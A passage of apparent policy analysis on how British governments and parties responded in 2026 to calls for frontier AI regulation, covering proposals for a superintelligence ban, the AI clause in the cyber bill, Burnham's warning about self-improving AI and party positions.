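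For a model like this one, the regulator is the more useful proposal. The ban would do more against a company in Britain that was trying to build superintelligence, because the company would be committing a crime long before it had anything to sell. A regulator whose powers applied only at release might not hear of the project in time, which is one reason the committee also wanted controls on training and internal use.

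Sobel was involved in calls for both a ban and a regulator. By September he chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which agreed a report on AI the day after he introduced his bill. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported that the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" for the whole AI supply chain. The report was largely about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy, which a ban on superintelligence would not address.

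### Narayan's claim that Britain already has a ban

Narayan responded to calls for a ban at Labour's party conference in September by saying that Britain had already "effectively banned" superintelligence, because the country lacked the data centres and energy to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

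Buyers told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer may train a model on its own material or on work it has licensed. Licensing enough text for a frontier model is difficult and expensive, and Buyers thought Narayan meant this. But a developer that trains on other people's work without permission is probably not committing a crime. It risks a civil claim, which only the owners of the work can bring and which they might settle for money.

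The courts have not settled how copyright applies to training either. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing said the closest case was Getty Images v Stability AI, about a model that generates pictures. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court rejected Getty's claim of secondary infringement because the model did not store copies of the photographs.

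The case points to a larger problem with Narayan's argument. Even if British copyright law stopped a company from training a model in Britain, the company could train it in the United States and then offer it to British customers. His argument therefore does not address the untested American model. Sobel's bill would at least cover such a model if it met the definition, because the bill bans deployment as well as development.

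Copyright is also an accidental safeguard. It exists to protect authors and artists, and a developer with enough licensed or self-generated material could comply with it while building a dangerous system. The safeguard could also disappear if ministers revived the exception for AI training that they once preferred.

The infrastructure argument was stronger in the short term. In July Narayan had told MPs that the United States had 75% of the world's data centre capacity and that Britain "barely features on the table", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He also said the government was not trying to spend heavily on its own frontier language model. No British company was likely to outbuild the largest American developers soon.

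But ministers were trying to remove this obstacle. Narayan put Britain's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and wanted much more by 2030. DSIT had estimated that Britain already had 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and Breese cites forecasts of between 3.3 and 6.3 gigawatts by 2030. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would require more computing than that. The government had also invested in Ineffable, which Kendall called an "AI superintelligence company". It is hard to see why ministers would put public money into the firm if they believed the law already stopped it from succeeding.

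### The government's other replies

The government's more cautious statements were easier to defend. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The letter did not rule out a ban or a regulator, but it gave no test for deciding when either was needed. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued separately against legislating.

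One could also argue that existing law already holds companies responsible for harm. Pinsent Masons reported that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, had found that businesses could be liable in private law for harm caused by AI even if they did not intend it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said OpenAI was responsible for what its agents had done, because only the people who developed and deployed them could have changed the outcome. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and courts can order compensation for a hacked business. But liability is much less useful against a disaster that costs more than any company could pay or leaves nobody able to sue.

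Burnham came closer to the committee's position on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him in Parliament. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that the prime minister wanted developers to report incidents rapidly and independent experts to check how they managed risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Both ideas addressed gaps the committee had found. Byrne welcomed them, then asked whether the companies would cooperate. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there had told him governments needed to intervene.

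## How the Burnham government answered calls for a law

Between July and December 2026, Burnham's ministers talked about the risk of losing control of AI far more openly than Starmer's had. They asked Parliament for powers to inspect and test some AI systems, but would not introduce a law specifically for frontier developers. On 30 November Burnham said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". Six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued on television that a national law could do more harm than good.

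### AI policy without DSIT

Under Starmer, one ministry, DSIT, sponsored AISI, sought investment in AI and was responsible for the promised frontier AI bill. Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day and separated these jobs. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, and innovation went to Reynolds's new business department. Narayan, the AI minister, worked for both departments.

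Several other ministers also had responsibilities for AI. Baroness Lloyd, who had turned down Lord Hunt's moratorium in January, was responsible for cyber security. Lisa Nandy worked with Narayan on social harms. Lord Vallance, who had defended voluntary testing as science minister, chaired an AI Taskforce that reported directly to Burnham, according to Narayan's written statement to MPs, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It dealt with growth and public services as well as risk.

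The new arrangement brought AI closer to the prime minister. Narayan attended cabinet, and by November AISI was briefing Burnham on the growing risks. But the arrangement made it less clear who should write a frontier AI bill. It also complicated scrutiny, because the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examines Reynolds's department, and AISI belonged to a different one.

In September, two months after Burnham took office, it was hard to tell what the government's policy on AI regulation was. On the 23rd, after MPs had asked about it, Narayan told Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, that he had not written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. He had published an article in the Times, and he enclosed a copy as an account of the government's approach.

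### The measures of 12 October

Narayan gave a fuller account at Imperial College London on 12 October. He began with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The first four inspectors had thousands of mills to cover. Narayan concluded in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that protecting people required expert institutions as well as new laws.

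This is a good argument for funding AISI but an awkward one for a minister resisting a bill, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, whereas AISI could examine a model only if the developer agreed. Narayan also said that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", about two weeks after telling Labour's conference that the country had effectively banned it.

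Most of the measures he announced that day were about defending Britain against AI-assisted attacks:

- The government would extend a programme that used frontier models to find weaknesses in its own software. In two pilots, its cyber experts had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code belonging to 18 departments.
- Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents caused serious harm. AISI would work on this with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.
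- Ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, to deal with AI incidents, near misses and loss of control.
- They would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify what developers said about their systems.

The software programme was the most advanced of these. Fixing a weakness in a department's software protects the department no matter who built the attacker's model, so it helps even against open-weight models from China that a British law could not recall. Fixing software does nothing, however, about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The response plan was still in its early stages, and the government had not yet decided what support to give verification.

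Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. They did not go far enough for people worried about developers' behaviour, because none yet required developers to do anything. Narayan told companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Sixteen companies had promised much the same at Seoul in 2024.

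He did say in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Lord Leong had used almost the same words for Starmer's government in February. Narayan told MPs that Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own technology. Sunak had made the same argument for creating AISI three years earlier.

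### A new clause in the cyber bill

A week later, on 19 October, the government went further and proposed an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The bill was already meant to toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and to extend them to data centres and managed IT providers. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

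The clause could apply to AI companies anywhere in the world, because the bill covers critical suppliers to essential services. Smith explained that if an energy company used an AI model, the model and its developer could both come within the bill's scope. The same could happen if the energy company built its own system on an open-weight model, even one whose developer it had never dealt with.

Whether the clause covered a developer would therefore depend on who used its model and for what, not directly on how powerful the model was. The clause might cover a modest system that helped run an electricity network but not a much more capable one with no customers in essential services. Most leading developers want to sell to hospitals, utilities and data centres, so the clause could cover many of the companies Labour had in mind in 2024.

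Ministers could use their broad discretion to inspect companies and test systems. They could also make developers carry out tests themselves, according to Smith, who criticised the clause. Companies that refused could face sanctions. Ministers planned to set the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry. Parliament can reject secondary legislation but can seldom amend it, so MPs and peers would have little control over which developers had to submit to testing, or how often.

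In August, the government had already proposed another strong power for the same bill. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reported that a senior minister would be able to order organisations in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier on national security grounds. The minister could also make them disable or remove products they already had. The government had adapted the idea from its powers to restrict equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei in British 5G networks.

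If ministers can treat AI developers like other technology suppliers, they could use this power to keep a dangerous model out of power stations and hospitals, but not to take it off general sale. The public might also never learn which company the government distrusted, because ministers would only be required to name the organisation receiving the order. That secrecy could protect intelligence sources, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether ministers were using the power well.

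Smith complained that the government had introduced the AI clause at the last substantive stage for amendments. She expected 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. The bill had still not become law on 30 November, when Burnham promised to pass it. He also said the government would propose another amendment committing ministers to review whether government services should follow the new rules too.

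The clause is a partial form of frontier regulation. It would give ministers a legal power to demand tests, which AISI lacks, and in that respect it could be stronger than the law Kyle described in 2024. The Cabinet Office also named loss of control among the risks the government wanted the cyber rules to address, so ministers were thinking about more than ordinary hacking.

But the bill is about the security of essential services. A model that gave useful advice on making a pathogen would not obviously be a cyber risk, and developers would have no general duty to submit a model before release. Much would depend on the later regulations, which a government could use to create a light scheme for reporting incidents or to require regular testing by nearly every large developer. In early December the clause did not yet bind anyone, and it was not the law for frontier developers that Labour had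 promised.

### Burnham's warning and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister. He warned mainly about AI that improves itself. If AI systems can do the research needed to build better systems, those systems can do that research better still, and progress may become too fast for people to follow. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports him as saying that AI development could soon involve few people or none.

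Burnham said he had formed this view after talking to AISI and the heads of AI companies. The previous Saturday he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He also asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. AISI's involvement makes the warning more credible, because a government institute has less reason to exaggerate than companies that can benefit from making their products sound powerful.

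He also pointed to a recent cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Investigations were continuing, but he said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's defences. If he was right, the attack showed what criminals or hostile states could do with AI, but it was not evidence that AI was about to improve itself without human direction.

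Burnham's answer to both dangers was an international agreement on what he called four guardrails. The table compares these guardrails with what Britain had at home.

| Guardrail | Position in Britain in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | AISI funded research on the problem, but no law required frontier developers to solve it |
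| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | The cyber bill would require reports of serious attacks, mainly from essential services and their IT providers |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | AISI tested models with developers' consent; the new clause could make some testing compulsory |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | The law banned some harmful uses, such as making intimate images of people without their consent |

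In September, in his first conference speech as Labour leader, Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to develop a new global code, as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. In November he called it the "Manchester Compact", after the city region he had led as mayor. He said AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries.

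The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact because both the United States and China belong to it. The two countries had agreed on a description of the risks at Bletchley, but Burnham was asking for more, including quick reports of incidents and independent checks on developers. The Prime Minister's Office did not say whether the compact would be binding or what would happen to a country that ignored it.

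An agreement that governments begin negotiating in 2027 could also come too late if AI is as close to improving itself as Burnham suggested. In Britain, he asked companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, as Sunak and Starmer had.

Burnham did strengthen the government's own capacity. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, to pursue the technology's opportunities and manage its dangers. The committee might settle some of the questions left by DSIT's abolition, since a prime minister can resolve disputes between departments. The October Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier models, using AI in cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say in the announcement how much of this was for testing.

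### Reynolds's two premises

On the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December, Reynolds argued against a law, saying it was "not as easy" as passing one and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

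He argued that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated, and that no country could deal with the problem alone. The most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China, and he thought rivalry between the two was driving much of the race. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying, "This is not something any one country could pass a law for."

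Together the premises make a serious argument that a law would make Britain give up a valuable technology and leave it no safer. But he needs both premises. Even a law with modest benefits could be worth passing if companies would stay, and a national law that made people much safer could be worth some delay in getting new models.

Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is a narrower aim than stopping dangerous development everywhere, and how strong the evidence for Reynolds's premises looks depends on which aim a law has.

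### The risk of losing access

Reynolds was speaking about access to the models that British businesses and public services want to use. Constantin, citing a report in the Guardian, says officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. A company could withhold early access and still sell to British customers.

The best figures on delays come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found, according to Smith, that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, which has an AI Act, compared with the United States. This gives Reynolds some support, but Britain had delays without a frontier AI law. The difference is also only four percentage points, and other laws or commercial decisions could explain part of it.

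A percentage of releases can be misleading as well, because it counts a minor update the same as a major new model. Losing one model that is exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities could hurt Britain more than waiting for several ordinary ones. A delay of a few weeks could matter to a country trying to repair its computer systems before attackers get in.

Britain's voluntary approach did not protect its access in 2026. Although Britain had passed no law, the United States imposed export restrictions in June and AISI lost early access in September.

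It may, however, have helped Britain recover. Narayan told MPs that the government had kept AISI's access by working with the companies and the US government, and that AISI was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers might have found it harder to work with them during a dispute over a new British law. The episode supports Reynolds's view that Britain depends on goodwill, but it also shows that goodwill provides little security.

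Companies' reactions would also depend on the law's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have reportedly supported legislation of some kind, are unlikely to leave Britain over a duty to report incidents or cooperate with testing that they already accept. A regulator that could ban their products on uncertain evidence would be a greater deterrent. Neither company can promise that the US government will let it cooperate.

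Reynolds's objection also applies to his own government's cyber bill. Smith's main worry about the new clause was that regulatory friction would slow British access to the best models. If compulsory testing endangers access, it does so whether ministers get the power to require it from a cyber law or an AI law. Reynolds could answer that discretion lets ministers hold the power in reserve, and that a permanent duty on every developer would be more provocative. That is a reasonable defence of the clause, but he would have to accept that some legal powers are compatible with access.

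The first premise is a plausible warning about a badly designed or very strict law, but a much weaker argument against having any law. Still, a compulsory testing law could not easily reproduce AISI's early access, because it would bind companies only once they wanted British customers.

### What one country can do

Reynolds's second premise is right about AI development, because a British ban would not stop companies from training models abroad and so would not remove the danger of self-improving AI that Burnham described. On the same BBC programme, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic and a backer of ControlAI, called for a pause in AI training. A pause would need the agreement of the countries where most training takes place.

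The premise is wrong about sales, because governments often set conditions for foreign products. Ministers were doing so for AI while Reynolds was arguing against a new law. In his October speech, Narayan said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. He also boasted that Britain had stood up to "the richest man in the world" and won, apparently referring to the dispute with Elon Musk over Grok. The cyber clause was itself an attempt by one country to regulate developers abroad.

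These examples do not prove that a frontier AI law would work. A company can block a harmful image tool for British users without changing its plans for the next model, but testing for dangerous abilities may delay a launch or require access to closely guarded systems. The more a law demands, the more likely a company is to decide that the British market is too small to justify complying.

Byrne is therefore right that Parliament can set terms, but he has not shown that companies would accept them. His case is strongest for requirements that cost companies little and several countries already want. Testing before release may become one of these. Constantin reports that Blaise Metreweli, head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called that week for such testing to become the norm. If other large markets adopted similar rules, a developer would gain less by avoiding Britain.

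Reynolds himself said that having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. That leaves room for a modest national law as well as an international agreement. Burnham's compact could even require such a law. If ministers promised other governments that independent experts could check frontier developers, they would need a way to make a reluctant developer comply.

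## The Conservatives and Reform UK after 2024

When Reynolds argued against a frontier AI law in December 2026, the parties to Labour's right were putting little pressure on him to pass one. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, had warned that overregulation would keep AI companies out of Britain. Reform UK, led by Nigel Farage, wanted fewer rules for business and more energy for data centres. Some Conservative peers wanted much stronger action on superintelligence, but few of the party's MPs had joined them.

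Reform's position matters more than its five seats in the 2024 election suggest. In March 2026, Reuters' *Factbox-Reform UK's platform* (2026) put the party well ahead of Labour and the Conservatives in the polls, with a general election due by 2029. Labour recovered some support after Burnham took over, as Boileau and colleagues noted in September, but Reform could still form the next government.

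### Badenoch's warning about overregulation

On 6 July 2026, two weeks before Burnham became prime minister, Badenoch told a conference in Westminster that Britain must not regulate so heavily that companies "don't even come here in the first place" (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). She compared AI to the internet in the early to mid-1990s. She said that "the cat's out of the bag" and "we can't control it", and she wanted Britain to be "ahead of the pack" in developing AI.

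Badenoch seems to have meant that no British government could stop the technology from advancing, not that AI systems would escape human control. Reynolds later started from a similar premise, that one country could not deal with the risks alone, but concluded that Britain needed international agreement, while Badenoch thought it needed to compete harder.

Her main complaints were about electricity and finance. She said British industry paid four times as much for energy as American industry, so the country would not get data centres. She also thought London's weak capital markets could push growing companies overseas. British start-ups had just raised $17 billion in six months, including a record $12.6 billion for AI companies. This suggests that existing regulation was not scaring off many investors, but her complaints could still be right, because a start-up can raise money in London,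 rent computing power abroad and later sell its shares in New York.

Boileau and colleagues made the stronger objection that politicians can influence how people use AI in Britain even if they cannot influence how American companies develop it. Declining to use that influence, they argued, gives those companies and foreign states free rein. Badenoch could accept this and still oppose a particular law, since she warned against too much regulation, not all regulation.

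Other Conservatives attacked Labour for different reasons. Alan Mak, in *Labour is squandering Britain’s lead on the AI revolution*, written while in the shadow cabinet, blamed tax rises and red tape. Labour had not introduced its frontier AI bill, so his complaint applied better to its general treatment of business than to its regulation of AI. Lewis Ormston, a former local election candidate writing for the website ConservativeHome, thought Labour was spending too little. He called its £500 million Sovereign AI fund "pocket change" compared with private investment, and noted that a new public research laboratory would get just £6 million a year. Ormston was giving a personal view, but his argument is difficult for a party that wants Britain to lead in AI and also wants lower taxes.

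In the Lords, the Conservative spokesman Lord Markham asked about jobs. Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records him citing Elon Musk's prediction that robots will outnumber people and nobody will work more than a few hours a week. Markham did not know whether Musk was right, but wanted the government to gather its best minds to produce its own forecast. He was asking ministers to prepare for AI's effects rather than regulate the companies causing them.

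Like Badenoch, Sunak favoured innovation and opposed an early law, but he also spoke at length about catastrophic risks and built an institute to study them. In February 2024 his ministers accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate for the most powerful models. Badenoch's remarks in July are compatible with that conclusion, but they do not show whether her party still holds it.

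### What Sunak has said since leaving office

Sunak stayed in Parliament as a backbencher. By March 2026 he was advising Goldman Sachs, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to *Rishi Sunak is giving advice to CEOs on AI* (2026). Microsoft and Anthropic were among the ten companies that had joined his testing plan at Bletchley.

In November 2025 Rishi Sunak told Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies such as OpenAI were volunteering their models for testing in London and working well with the researchers there (*ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, 2025). Olson thought his view of AI had softened considerably since 2023. His position on legislation had changed less, since he had opposed an early law even while warning about superintelligence. The bigger change was that he now opposed regulation outright, rather than only for the time being.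 Ten months later Anthropic, one of the companies he advised, released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, which weakened his case for relying on voluntary testing.

In 2026 Sunak gave a long account of the Bletchley summit to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Smith's podcast. He said the idea came from his meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023. They told him that their models were improving faster than they had expected, and that the risks would arrive while he was in office. He said he thought about it overnight and told his staff the next morning that they had to do something. His account fits the timing of his change of policy in 2023, but he gave it three years later, to an executive of a company he advised.

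He also said that it would have been easier to leave China out and that he had consulted President Biden and senior American officials before inviting it.

Sunak said the most important agreement at Bletchley was that countries would develop the expertise to evaluate models themselves. He also said that companies had agreed to share their models with government institutes before deployment, a firmer promise than the published text contains. He still thought the summit had struck the right balance between keeping people safe and letting the industry grow. He approved of Anthropic's decision to limit the release of an earlier Mythos model so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers got hold of it. That was a sensible precaution, but Anthropic was free not to take it.

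By then Sunak seemed more worried about jobs. He told Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that earlier technologies had always eventually created new work, but that AI might destroy jobs too quickly, and in too many occupations at once, for workers to move elsewhere. As evidence of AI's speed, he said the telephone had taken 50 years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT two months. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because telephone companies had to run a wire to every customer, whereas ChatGPT reached people who already had a computer and an internet connection. Trying a chatbot is also much easier than replacing an employee with one.

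Sunak suggested changing the tax system to favour labour and encouraging workers to learn to use AI. He regretted not speaking to the country more about the coming change while prime minister, and thought any prime minister should make it one of about three personal priorities. But he believed the bigger risk was that Britain would adopt AI too slowly. He feared that if Western publics continued to distrust the technology, their governments might restrict or ban it and lose the benefits.

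He was less critical of Labour than his party was. He told Elliott that Starmer's technology secretaries were broadly doing the right things. Like many Conservatives, he disliked ministers "picking winners" through the Sovereign AI fund, but he saw value in supporting companies that might become national assets. He was not especially concerned about the energy prices central to Badenoch's case, and he worried less than some colleagues that closer ties with the EU would bring heavier AI rules.

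### The Conservatives who want binding rules

The sharpest disagreement is in the House of Lords. Lord Fairfax wants an international agreement against superintelligence, and Lord Goldsmith (the former minister Zac Goldsmith) thinks governments could police one. On the other side, Lord Ranger has said that most experts do not expect superintelligence before the 2040s, and Lord Young of Acton opposes a new regulator because of the cost to new companies.

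Ranger's forecast is a good reason not to panic, but it supports light regulation only if governments could act quickly once the danger was closer. Fairfax wants a treaty, which could take many years to negotiate, so he would have reason to start now even if he accepted Ranger's date. Young's objection is stronger against a law covering every business that uses AI than against one limited to a few frontier developers, which are already large.

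Viscount Camrose, Sunak's former AI minister, stands between the two groups, since he now wants off-switches and independent oversight for the most dangerous systems. Markham, also speaking for the party, has rejected a moratorium. These positions are compatible, because a government can regulate the most dangerous systems without trying to stop their development. Camrose's proposal also follows naturally from the concession he and his fellow ministers made in 2024, but it is harder to reconcile with Badenoch's remark that "we can't control it".

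The split has hardly reached the Commons, where only three Conservative MPs were on ControlAI's list of supporters in May 2026. The party leadership has not adopted Fairfax and Goldsmith's alarm as policy. A Conservative who wants to persuade Badenoch would probably do better to argue from national security than to call for regulation. She has said that Britain must build up its own AI capabilities, and a country worried about depending on foreign models has reason to have its own experts examine them.

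### Reform UK's offer to the industry

Boileau and colleagues quote Reform's promise of a "pro-innovation environment that encourages experimentation and attracts top talent". This goes further than the party's 2024 manifesto, which did not mention AI, but developers cannot tell from it which rules would apply. Most of what the party would do for the industry comes from its policies on energy, investment and data.

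Farage has linked AI most clearly to energy. In a speech that Gawain Towler quotes in *The Coming Storm*, he said Britain would need more energy than it had ever produced to take part in AI, data centres and cryptocurrency, and that he would get it from oil, gas and nuclear power. He also said Reform was the only party really thinking about this. That was wrong, because Labour had designed its AI Growth Zones partly to get electricity to data centres faster.

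More power stations would not fully solve the problem of supplying data centres, because developers were struggling to connect to the grid and nuclear plants take years to build. *What do Reform UK think?*, a policy tracker kept by the consultancy Cavendish, says the party would also require underground cables for new energy infrastructure and ban large battery storage systems on safety grounds. Underground cables usually cost more than overhead lines, and batteries can help a grid cope with peaks in demand, so both policies could make it harder to supply the data centres Farage wants.

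In February 2026, the party's deputy leader, Richard Tice, proposed combining local government pension funds into a British sovereign wealth fund of up to £575 billion, according to the right-wing politics site Guido Fawkes (2026). Cavendish puts the figure at £500 billion and lists AI and data among the fund's proposed investments. Most of the money is already invested for council workers' pensions, so comparing the fund with Labour's £500 million for Sovereign AI is misleading. Tice also said the fund would mainly own listed shares, so it might do little for young AI companies that are not yet listed.

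Reform's other technology plans would mostly remove rules. In August 2026 its economics chief, Robert Jenrick, a former Conservative minister, said the party would replace GDPR, the data-protection regime Britain inherited from the EU, with a "light-touch" law. City AM's *Jenrick pledges reform for small businesses* reported that the party cited research suggesting European data rules had cut venture capital investment in technology firms by more than 20%. Even if that figure is right, the rules also protect people, for example by setting conditions for automated decisions. A job applicant rejected by software could lose that protection unless Reform's new law kept it.

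Reform UK's main concern about the internet is free speech. The party would repeal the Online Safety Act in full, under the slogan "Police the streets, not the tweets". Repeal would also undo one of Labour's few legal steps on AI harm, because ministers had been seeking powers to bring more chatbots under the Act. A Reform government could still ban particular uses of AI through criminal law, as Labour did with intimate deepfakes, but it would need another way to make chatbot companies prevent harm.

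The promise to attract "top talent" may conflict with Reform's promise to tighten immigration. The party's "Britannia Card" policy would exempt wealthy newcomers from British tax on foreign income and assets for ten years in return for £250,000. This might appeal to a founder who had already sold a company, but a young researcher choosing between London and San Francisco is less likely to have the money.

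### Subjects on which Reform has no stated position

Cavendish lists no Reform policy on frontier developers, pre-release testing, AISI or catastrophic risk from AI, and the party appears to have no stated position on any of them. None of the five MPs elected for Reform in 2024 was on ControlAI's list in May 2026, but this count leaves out MPs who joined the party later. Five MPs are also too few for their absence to be good evidence that the party opposes the campaign.

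The gap matters most for AISI, because a new government could expand the institute, change its purpose or close it without a new law. Reform's dislike of regulation does not indicate which it would choose, because AISI is not a regulator. The institute studies cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and a party that emphasises national security might want that work to continue. But Reform has also promised to cut up to 68,500 civil service jobs, and AISI's staff work for the government.

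Jobs are another gap in Reform's AI policy. The party has proposed wage subsidies for small employers and a retention bonus for apprentices, according to Boileau and colleagues. These could help people move into work that AI does less well, but Reform presents them as education policy, not as a response to AI.

Zia Yusuf, who had founded and sold a company, told Reform UK's 2025 conference that the party needed an "AI tsar", praised Britain's AI talent and called for lower energy prices. Sifted's *'Huge work to do to become credible'* (2025) reported that both of the conference's technology sessions were about cryptocurrency and were sponsored by companies in that business. An AI tsar could promote the AI industry, oversee it or do both, so the title alone is little guide to the party's policy.

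Towler, a commentator who supports Reform, has a much clearer view of the danger. He fears that self-improving systems could come to treat people as obstacles, and that unemployed office workers might attack data centres. He wants a Reform government to require kill switches and audited safety research, and to ban AI from improving itself autonomously without parliamentary oversight. He would also tax AI companies to pay for retraining and give tax breaks to employers that keep human workers.

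He would also require the most capable models to be open source, presumably so that a few foreign companies could not control them. This would work against his other proposals, because a kill switch would not work on copies that people had already downloaded.

His article is not party policy, but it shows that a Reform supporter can favour strict AI regulation out of concern for national independence and workers. In the United States, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, already attacks AI from the populist right. Elliott thought Britain had no equally prominent counterpart. Farage would have a strong incentive to take on that role if large numbers of office workers began losing their jobs, but he would have to reconcile it with his support for building many data centres.

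### How the two parties differ

The Conservatives and Reform both centre their growth plans on cheaper energy and deregulation. On AI, they compete mainly over who would do more to help business, and neither leadership has campaigned on the dangers of frontier models. The table compares their positions up to December 2026.

| Subject | Conservatives | Reform UK |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | The leader warns against overregulation; ministers in 2024 expected an eventual law | No stated position |
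| Energy for data centres | Lower industrial energy costs | More oil, gas and nuclear power |
| Public investment in AI | Better conditions for business, with less reliance on industrial strategy | A sovereign wealth fund that would invest in AI among other things |
| Online harm | Passed the Online Safety Act; support a social media ban for under-16s in principle | Would repeal the Online Safety Act |
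| AI and jobs | Asked the government for an official forecast | No specific policy; support for apprenticeships and technical training |
| Superintelligence | The party's spokesman opposed a moratorium; some peers want a ban | No stated position |

The Conservatives and Reform disagree most clearly about online harm. The Online Safety Act became law under Sunak, and the Conservatives claimed credit when Starmer's government decided to keep children under 16 off social media. They are therefore willing to regulate technology companies to protect children. Reform objects to the Act, the main law that does this, because it thinks the Act restricts speech.

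The two parties also disagree about the state's role in the economy, with Reform favouring more intervention. Badenoch thinks Britain will keep its AI companies by improving conditions for business. Tice wants a public fund to invest in strategic industries, which is closer to Labour's Sovereign AI fund, though on a far larger scale.

### Burnham's warning and the parties to his right

Burnham's warning on 30 November tested these positions harder than anything in the 2024 campaign had. Early coverage, such as *Burnham* (Self, 2026), concentrated on what the prime minister and AISI had said, so the two parties' earlier statements are the best guide to how they differ from him.

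AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, had written to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Self quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. They were highly uncertain whether AI would outrun people's ability to control it, but warned that clear proof of a sharp acceleration might come only after it had begun.

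This is awkward for the Conservatives' 2024 policy of legislating once governments understood the risks better. If de Zoete and Burnikell are right, ministers who wait for that understanding could act too late. Badenoch might answer that a British law would not slow self-improvement in an American laboratory. She could then support Burnham's international compact while opposing a regulator at home, which is roughly the position Reynolds reached a week later. Camrose's proposals for off-switches and independent oversight go further and match two of Burnham's four guardrails fairly closely.

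Reform has fewer existing positions to build on. Burnham wants independent experts to check developers' work, but Reform has not said whether the government should employ such experts. Towler's proposed ban on unsupervised AI self-improvement is the idea on Reform's side closest to Burnham's warning, but Farage has not adopted it.

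## The Liberal Democrats and the Greens after 2024

The Liberal Democrats and the Greens have both asked for tougher treatment of technology companies than Labour has offered. The Liberal Democrats worry most about depending on American firms, while the Greens have campaigned hardest against the data centres that AI needs. In autumn 2026, both parties added the danger of losing control of AI to these earlier concerns.

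### Independence from American companies

On 22 April 2026 the Liberal Democrats published a plan for "AI Digital Independence", arguing that Donald Trump could shut off services the British state relies on. Victoria Collins, their technology spokesperson in the Commons, said Britain had been content to be "a digital colony of Silicon Valley". She had asked ministers how much of the state ran on foreign systems. They replied that 55% of central government organisations kept more than 60% of their digital systems in the cloud, and that all those surveyed used one of two American providers.

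The Liberal Democrats also counted nearly £8 billion of active government contracts with big American technology firms. About two-thirds of that was with Accenture and DXC, which mainly advise on IT systems and run them. The party listed no contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic. Its figures therefore show that the government depends on a few foreign suppliers, but they are weak evidence of how much it depends on frontier models.

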